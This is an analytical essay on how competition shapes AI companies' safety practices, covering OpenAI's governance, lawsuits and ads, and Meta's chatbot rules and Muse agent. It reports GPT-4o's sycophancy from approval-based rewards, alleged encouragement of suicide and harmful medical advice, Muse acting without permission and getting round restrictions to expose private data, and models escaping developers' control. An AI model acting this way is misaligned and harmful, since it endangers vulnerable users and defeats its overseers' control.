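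Comparing GPT-4's six months of testing with GPT-4o's one week exaggerates the change, because GPT-4 was far more capable than anything OpenAI had released before, while GPT-4o mostly added speed, speech and better handling of images. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing, and automated tests are poor at finding an ability nobody has thought to look for. The choice of launch date is better evidence of OpenAI's motives than the length of testing. If executives set the date to launch before Google and then fitted the tests in before it, ordinary product competition would explain their decision, whereas a belief that the first company to reach AGI wins everything would not explain why one day in May mattered.

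### Agreements not to criticise

Outsiders learned little of this at the time, partly because OpenAI restricted what former staff could say. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

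Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the threat and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

Executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew. The effect of the agreements matters more for judging OpenAI's record than who knew about them. The people best placed to report that the company had overruled an objection stood to lose a fortune by doing so. A lack of public complaints before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that staff were satisfied.

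### What the foundation can block

By late 2024, investors were pressing OpenAI to change its structure. According to The Conversation, a $6.6 billion funding round would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without caps on profits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) noted that OpenAI's first plan would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pushed for changes. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the charity would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider its mission as well as its shareholders.

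OpenAI dropped the profit cap anyway. It said, as quoted in Advisor Perspectives (2025), that a cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not when there were many. A capped company would struggle to attract investors who could back an uncapped rival. But OpenAI had justified the cap partly as a protection against reckless deployment, which competition makes more tempting.

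OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists most of the foundation's powers.

| Decision | Who can block it |
|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt the release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds |
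| Choosing the company's directors | Only the foundation's board can appoint them, and it can remove them |
| Changing the mission, selling the company or creating new shares that carry votes for directors | The company needs the foundation's written approval |
| Giving up the foundation's control | The foundation decides, but must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice |
| Prices, advertising and launches that raise no safety or security issue | The foundation has no specific veto, though it can replace the directors |

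On questions of safety or security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role". *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics at Not For Private Gain, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

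Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that oversight at OpenAI has a practical effect, but it is limited because OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or for how long. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee or that it asks for little.

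The committee may be unable to win a serious dispute. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that it had any staff of its own. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about earlier containment failures before the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

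The foundation's wealth creates a further conflict. Its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. If halting a release lowered the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion, twice what it had pledged to give away over the following year.

Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) compares the legal structures of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. That is too sweeping, since Kolter's committee delayed models, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns (AP, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Critics have also emphasised that OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, but the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety should matter more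 than that wording, if someone enforces it.

### The promise since 2018

The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, including the promise to stop competing. OpenAI agreed with California to keep publishing it, and Delaware's conditions also require the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five new principles that do not mention stopping for a rival. Altman expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

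Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI has never withdrawn its promise to step aside. The company has given little public indication of how it regards the promise, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to explain.

The question is now a practical one. Altman said in 2026 that he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and Brockman told Stratechery, "we're into the AGI era now". Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with an emphasis on safety, narrowly led a common index of public models in November. OpenAI could answer that its unreleased models are better, that Anthropic does not share its values, or that several projects are level and so none is about to win. Each answer may be true, but if all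 of them are acceptable, it is hard to imagine when OpenAI would have to stop.

American antitrust law may be another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit output or divide up a market. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of the law may deter even beneficial cooperation on safety. The Charter's promise would have one large competitor leave the race to help another, which goes much further than sharing test results.

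In his interview, Brockman described a different kind of restraint, in which OpenAI would raise its standards for safety, security and alignment as its models became more capable. He said these requirements were becoming almost the bottleneck to development. This policy requires OpenAI to slow down when its own models fall short of these standards, as it did when it paused training later that month, but not when a more careful rival is ahead.

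## ChatGPT, user attachment and advertising

Most of OpenAI's formal safeguards concern catastrophes, but many of the people suing the company complain about ordinary conversations. They allege that ChatGPT flattered vulnerable users, reinforced their delusions and in some cases encouraged them to kill themselves. Flattery may keep users coming back, which companies with consumer products want, but it does not bring AGI closer.

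### How training on approval produces flattery

Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter "sycophancy". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as pursuing human approval above all else, for instance by giving answers that look better to human raters without actually improving.

A model can learn to agree with users without being told to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff first train a model on good sample answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. People often like to hear that they are right, so a signal based on their approval can reward agreement.

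Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw, and an honest answer scores 9 out of 10 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 4 for quality and 9 for approval. If approval has a weight of *w* in the total and quality has the rest, the honest answer scores 9 − 4*w* and the flattering one 4 + 5*w*. At a weight of 40%, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.0. Above about 56%, the flattering answer does, and at 60% it leads by 7.0 to 6.6. Several small changes that each look harmless can therefore together reverse which answer the model learns to give.

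### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model it had launched in May 2024 after about a week of tests for catastrophic risks. The update changed how the model used its memory of past chats, gave it fresher data and added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

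The update did well in OpenAI's tests. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, though staff also checked answers about suicide and health. OpenAI also tried the update with a small number of users, comparing it with the previous version on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update.

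None of these tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that research was not part of its launch process. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. Their doubts led OpenAI to consider holding the update back, but it went ahead with the launch because users in the trial had responded well.

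The trial was a poor test for this fault. OpenAI had just trained the model to win users' approval, so users in the trial were likely to approve of its answers whether or not the answers were good for them. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval, and OpenAI gave those impressions less weight because they were subjective.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model praised bad ideas and reinforced users' anger or self-doubt. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, the model replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the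 model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A few days later OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat faults such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also admitted that it had not made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a main focus of its safety work.

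The quick withdrawal gives some support to the case for iterative deployment, but OpenAI could have caught the problem before releasing the model to hundreds of millions of users, because its own testers had said the model felt wrong. Their objection was vague, whereas Google's reviewers had judged Bard too likely to do harm before its launch. OpenAI's account also mentions neither a deadline nor a rival. The company habitually trusted metrics over judgement, and those metrics measured how much people liked the product.

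### What the plaintiffs allege

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Raine had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, so an update that ran for a few days in late April cannot explain those conversations. The complaint is about the design of GPT-4o more generally. His parents also note that OpenAI could detect and block requests for copyrighted material but did not use that technology to stop conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported that the family's lawyers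 promised to prove that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market to make billions.

Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025). In December the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself, and the heirs alleged that ChatGPT intensified his paranoia and directed it at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

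Later plaintiffs extended the claims to medical and drug advice. The parents of a 19-year-old student who died in May 2025 allege that ChatGPT recommended the drug combination that killed him, and that OpenAI had removed safety measures to increase engagement (PPC Land, 2026). Another family alleges that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, to stop taking her medication. The family's lawyers note that OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user wants, while its guidance on medical advice is weaker (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*).

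The comparison with copyright, which Raine's parents also make, is good evidence that OpenAI could build firm limits when it wanted to, but weaker evidence that the same kind of limit would have worked here. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and a model that refused them all would withhold a lot of useful information. A narrower rule against planning someone's withdrawal from a prescribed drug would have withheld much less of it.

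The most direct allegation that executives overruled staff concerns a mass shooting. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user for planning gun violence, and the company closed the account. Eight months later, according to the authorities, the 18-year-old user killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported on thirty legal complaints by people who were at the school she attacked. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators had recommended telling the Canadian police, and that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them.

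Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more followed on October 14. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to build trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The complaints are therefore closer to one investigation than to eight separate ones.

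### OpenAI's defence and the state of the cases

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* summarises the company's reply to Raine's parents. OpenAI argued that Raine had broken its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. It also wrote that he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, that a medication made them worse, and that people around him had ignored his pleas for help. OpenAI says the complaint quotes his chats selectively; the full logs are under seal.

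The point about Raine's history is serious, since a court has to decide whether he would have died without ChatGPT. The point about the terms of service is much weaker, because a suicidal teenager is unlikely to be restrained by a contract. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the Tumbler Ridge decision or that the investigators reported to him. He also denied that public relations or politics played any role. Both sides agree that OpenAI considered a referral to the police and decided against it, but they disagree about who decided and why. Internal records could settle the dispute.

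OpenAI also has a defence that would apply to nearly all the cases, which is that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product and so falls outside product liability law. The company calls it a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In a separate case against Character.AI, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. In October 2026 OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT is a service, in three suits over a shooting at Florida State University. It added that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

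The rulings so far have been about procedure. Judge Stephen Murphy, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, grouped twelve cases for joint handling in San Francisco and paused them until a judge was assigned to the group. OpenAI supported the grouping, while Raine's father and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that in April a federal judge let a separate suit by Soelberg's estate go ahead alongside the one over his mother's death. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame for either death.

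The San Francisco group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest comes from Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Habib told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that they had convinced the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths, or on what OpenAI's staff knew before they released GPT-4o. The claims about internal warnings and deleted safeguards matter most for judging whether OpenAI treated ethics as an obstacle, but they remain allegations.

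### Users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

These numbers make it hard to treat such conversations as a rare misuse of ChatGPT. If the model handled only one in a hundred of the suicidal conversations badly, it would fail about 12,000 people a week. The numbers do not show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. Some of those people would have been in distress anyway, and a chatbot that sends them to a doctor or a helpline helps them.

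OpenAI has added safeguards since the first lawsuit. It barred ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 and introduced parental controls. Thubron reported that the company relaxed some of its restrictions on mental health topics about a month after adding them. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app, and in August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around suicide and sexual content.

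Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that the states' allegations may all predate ChatGPT's version for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of that version's protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they did. OpenAI replied to the states that it preferred rules for the whole AI industry to rules for one company. Industry-wide rules would stop a rival from attracting teenagers with a less protective product, but OpenAI can add most of these protections without waiting for them.

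### Hitzig's resignation and the argument about ads

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on February 9, 2026, because the company had begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that she gave her reasons in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit".

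People have confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to ChatGPT, creating what Hitzig called an "archive of human candor". She thinks a company that sells ads based on such an archive could manipulate people in ways nobody knows how to prevent, though she accepts that models are expensive to run and does not object to advertising as such. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* stressed that she did not expect OpenAI to keep its promises. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* called the warning valid but doubted that anyone was listening.

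OpenAI had made several promises. It wrote five principles before it began testing ads, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*:

- Advertising should serve the company's mission.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.
- Conversations stay private.
- Users have choice and control.
- Users' trust and experience come before revenue.

Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch* reported that the ads are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answers, and that OpenAI said it would keep them away from sensitive topics.

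Even with the promise of privacy, conversations can still influence which ads users see. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a system in which a language model infers what a user wants from several turns of a conversation, an auction picks an advertiser, and the ad appears. A system can do this without showing advertisers the conversation, but it still uses what people confide to sell them things. The description is OpenAI's own, so outsiders have to take much of the separation between conversations and advertisers on trust.

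Even if ads never influence ChatGPT's answers, they could give OpenAI a financial reason to favor models that keep people talking. A subscriber who sends twice as many messages uses more of OpenAI's chips but pays the same fee, while each extra message on a free plan with ads is another chance to show one. OpenAI already looked at patterns of use when it compared versions of GPT-4o in 2025. If it chooses between two future models partly by how long people keep talking, advertising makes the more absorbing one more profitable.

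This part of the case against ads is still a prediction, but it is stronger than the fear that ChatGPT will put sponsored products in its replies, which users could notice and OpenAI has expressly ruled out. The flattering update came out about ten months before the first ads, so OpenAI did not need advertising to reward user approval too heavily. No public evidence shows that the ad business has since influenced how OpenAI trains its models.

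### The advertising business since February

Within two months of the launch, OpenAI had more than 600 advertisers and was earning ad revenue at an annual rate of over $100 million. By the end of August, it had tens of thousands of advertisers and an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported that by October 21 more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were expanding to 89 countries.

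As The Daily Upside explained, a rate of $1 billion a year does not mean that OpenAI will earn $1 billion in a year. In April the company said it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) relayed a report that it was on course to book that much. This is hard to reconcile with the August rate of $1 billion a year. Even if ads had earned money at that rate from the first day, they would have brought in only about $0.55 billion by August, and reaching $2.5 billion would require nearly six times the August rate for the last four months of the year. The larger figure may include orders that advertisers have placed but not yet paid for. Some agencies were disappointed with the results of their campaigns, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

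ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so advertising revenue at the August rate comes to less than a dollar per user per year. OpenAI can raise that figure by charging advertisers more, showing more ads or keeping people in ChatGPT for longer. In September it began testing agents sponsored by businesses.

### The cost of AGI or the habits of consumer internet companies

OpenAI itself connects ads with AGI. Benji Shomair, its vice president of monetization, said at a media conference in New York that fulfilling the company's mission "actually requires" an ad business, because far more people will use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it. His argument is about access to AI rather than research funding, but ads can help with both, since they can pay for the chips that free users need and leave more subscription revenue for training.

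Advertising revenue is so far small compared with what OpenAI earns and spends. The company took in $20 billion in 2025, spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing and reportedly planned $115 billion of capital spending by 2029, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. A billion dollars a year from ads equals 5% of the 2025 revenue. The ad income may matter more to investors than to the research budget. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) linked the announcement to pressure to justify a valuation of $852 billion before an expected share listing.

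The alternative explanation is that OpenAI did what consumer internet companies usually do. Shomair helped build Meta's ad business before he joined OpenAI, and Hitzig's essay compared the company to Facebook. Meta and YouTube didn't need a race to AGI to build apps that hold people's attention. In 2026 a California jury found both companies liable for harm to a child, and the judge who upheld the verdict that June cited evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the child regardless of the content she saw, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*.

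This explanation fits the evidence on ChatGPT better. A company with hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing would sell ads and train its chatbot to please them even if it had no interest in AGI. The April 2025 update did nothing for OpenAI's research. Most of the allegations in the lawsuits would be just as serious if OpenAI had no rivals in the AI race, though a lawyer quoted by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, called the suits further evidence that the "AI arms race" must stop.

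Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants to build AGI and faces the same kinds of costs. In February 2026 it ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked ads in chatbots, including one in which a therapist interrupts his advice to plug a dating site. AdExchanger cited figures showing that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of 225,000 in mid-February. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, so refusing ads costs it far less than it would cost OpenAI. A lab can evidently pursue AGI without selling ads, but one that has a billion mostly free users and needs more capital has a strong reason to sell them.

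That need could still lead OpenAI to weaken its promises. When the ads began, the company guaranteed that it would always offer an ad-free plan, but it did not rule out putting ads in more of its paid plans. In October 2026, ads appeared only on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go.

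## Meta and xAI, two companies trying to catch up

Meta and xAI have spent most of the race behind OpenAI, which already had the world's most popular chatbot when it began selling ads in it. On a simple view of competition, being behind should make them more careless. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that trails the leader by 0.2 in capability can win only if its safety level is more than 0.2 below the leader's. In August 2025, Gizmodo's *Meta Told AI to Go Ahead and Be ‘Sensual’ With Kids* described Meta as "playing from behind" and apparently cutting corners to catch up.

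A trailing company's carelessness supports this view only if the company was more careful before it fell behind, or if the leading companies are more careful.

### Meta's ethics teams and chatbot rules

Meta was already cutting ethics staff before the race began. In September 2022, almost three months before ChatGPT came out, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reported that the company had closed the team only a year after one of its vice presidents had promoted it.

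In November 2023 Meta also split up its Responsible AI team, whose job was to prevent harm from the company's AI. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) reported that most members joined the generative AI product group and others went to AI infrastructure, and linked the change to a plan to put more resources into generative AI. Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said in International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* that the company would keep investing in responsible AI and that the former members would still support such work.

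Microsoft had defended closing its Ethics and Society team in much the same way, and the defence has the same weakness, since the staff may end up answering to managers with launch dates to meet. But Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models and was hardly trailing when it made its cuts. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* noted that X, Elon Musk's social network, had cut its ethical AI staff too. Companies in quite different positions made similar cuts, so Meta's need to catch up is a poor explanation for its decision.

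Unlike in the other cases, the people at Meta who were supposed to object to its chatbot rules had approved them. In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although it prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed Meta AI to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent a story that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as the story carried a disclaimer that it was untrue. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

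Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Horwitz asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the new version.

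The passages seem unlikely to have been a simple mistake, since so many departments had approved them. Meta had also been warned earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbot was having sexual conversations with users, including children, and 28 state attorneys general wrote to the company about it in May, according to Quartz's *Attorneys general tell AI companies to protect kids*. The passages stayed in the rules until a reporter asked about them in August. Later that month, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and twelve other AI companies, wishing them "all success in the race for AI dominance" and warning that the companies would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children.

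Despite that remark, there is little sign that the race produced these rules. Nothing that Horwitz reported from the document mentions a rival or a deadline. The document discussed harm in some detail, and even suggested deflecting a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift by showing her holding an enormous fish. Meta may have wanted permissive chatbots because people spend more time with them, but social media companies ordinarily have that motive. More independent reviewers might have helped more than extra time.

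### The superintelligence lab and the launch of Muse

In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rebuilt the company's AI division around "personal superintelligence", an assistant more capable than any human one. He hired Alexandr Wang to develop models and Nat Friedman to turn them into products. The two then recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google with nine-figure pay packages, according to The Indian Express's *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) described the division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, as an attempt to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new team's first product was Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos.

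Its most important product so far is Muse, an agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel through a person's own apps. (Meta also uses the name for its AI models.) Meta could have released a version by April 2026, but in tests with employees, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that in April the company had put off the launch to improve security, according to BOL News' *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments*. Meta's safeguards include a second AI agent that monitors what Muse is about to do.

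In August, a similar agent from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, began to gain popularity quickly. Three people with knowledge of the matter said Zuckerberg then met Wang and Friedman and declared Muse ready to release despite the risks. Two of those people said Wang and Friedman knew of safety problems in recent tests, including one in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched Muse on September 8.

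A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct was the reason and pointed out that the company had delayed Muse "to make sure we got this right". Safety concerns kept a usable product off the market for about five months, while Meta was looking for new revenue to justify more than $130 billion of spending in 2026 on chips and other infrastructure. The dispute is about why the delay ended when it did. Shah said the extra work had let Muse "cross the threshold" of safety for release. If so, Instinct's success may only have coincided with the end of that work.

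That is harder to believe given that employees were still reporting serious faults in the week of the launch. In one case, someone asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its restrictions and exposed private iCloud photos. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described further internal posts. One employee, who had never discussed banking with Muse, received two bank balances and feared they belonged to somebody else.

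Another employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A colleague had found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Encryption protects a message in transit, but a notification can show the text after the phone has decrypted it, so Muse did not need to break the encryption. This fault came from a default setting that somebody had chosen, whereas the one involving bank balances came from a model behaving unpredictably. A privacy reviewer with a list of Muse's permissions could have questioned the setting before the launch.

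The Indian Express judged that Muse had had only a few safety "hiccups" by October, and Meta benefited from launching early. Muse came out three weeks before OpenAI announced a rival agent, Dots, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by mid-November. If the three sources are right, Zuckerberg overrode a safety concern because of a competitor, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a company launching sooner because of a rival. But Meta was not behind in this market, and the competitor was a tiny start-up. Meta's years of trailing in chatbots and coding tools contributed indirectly, by making Zuckerberg more anxious to be first with agents.

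### Meta's case against slowing down

On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that everyone should have access to superintelligence. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he wrote that any policy that slowed American model releases "even by a month" could significantly endanger American leadership. Eight days later, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies' positions, although the essay could not have been a reply to the announcement.

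Zuckerberg mainly argues that concentrated power is a bigger danger than any of the specific risks others in the industry discuss. If one company or government controls the best AI, he says, nobody can check it, whereas people and institutions with competing interests can check each other. Meta therefore released the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of its model Muse Glimmer, so that anyone could run it on their own computer.

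Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* accepted that concentrated power is frightening but objected that Zuckerberg had turned safety into a question of who has AI, when models were already escaping their developers' control. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that Meta's models had also hacked another company. Distributing AI widely would help against a company that abuses its power, but it would do nothing to stop a model that its developer can't control. It also removes the ability to withdraw a model, on which the best arguments for early release depend. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within a day, but Meta cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

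Platformer also pointed out how well the essay's proposals suit Meta. Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions on training data and legal protection for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is most useful to a company whose rivals have the stronger models. Meta's position in the race therefore affects which risks it has reason to emphasise, though Zuckerberg could still be right about the danger of concentration. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that otherwise ridiculed Zuckerberg, agreed that open models matter. Zuckerberg's staff were not unanimous. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, had signed the July statement in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government for ways to slow development.

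In September, when the heads of several rival labs supported a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg declined to join them. He wrote that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to go only as fast as was safe, partly because it faced "significant liability", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). As proof, he wrote that Meta had delayed Muse without first asking everyone else to do the same. But the three people who described the August meeting said Zuckerberg ended that delay when a rival became popular. If they are right, his example shows a weakness in leaving each company to choose its own pace, because competition can cut a delay short.

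Zuckerberg's better argument was that labs should use most of their computing power to serve people rather than to race to build AI that improves itself. If Meta does this, it will do less than some of its rivals to speed up the most dangerous kind of progress, even while it rushes its products to market.

Zuckerberg's August essay also changed who sets Meta's safety rules, at least formally. He said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power because it can halt a release. Meta's board may also never consider product decisions such as Muse's access to notifications, because the criteria it approves are for models.

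### Grok's antisemitism and the missing system card

Elon Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and backed the coordinated slowdown in September 2026. His own AI company, xAI, has been among the least forthcoming about safety. SpaceX now owns the company, which is called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

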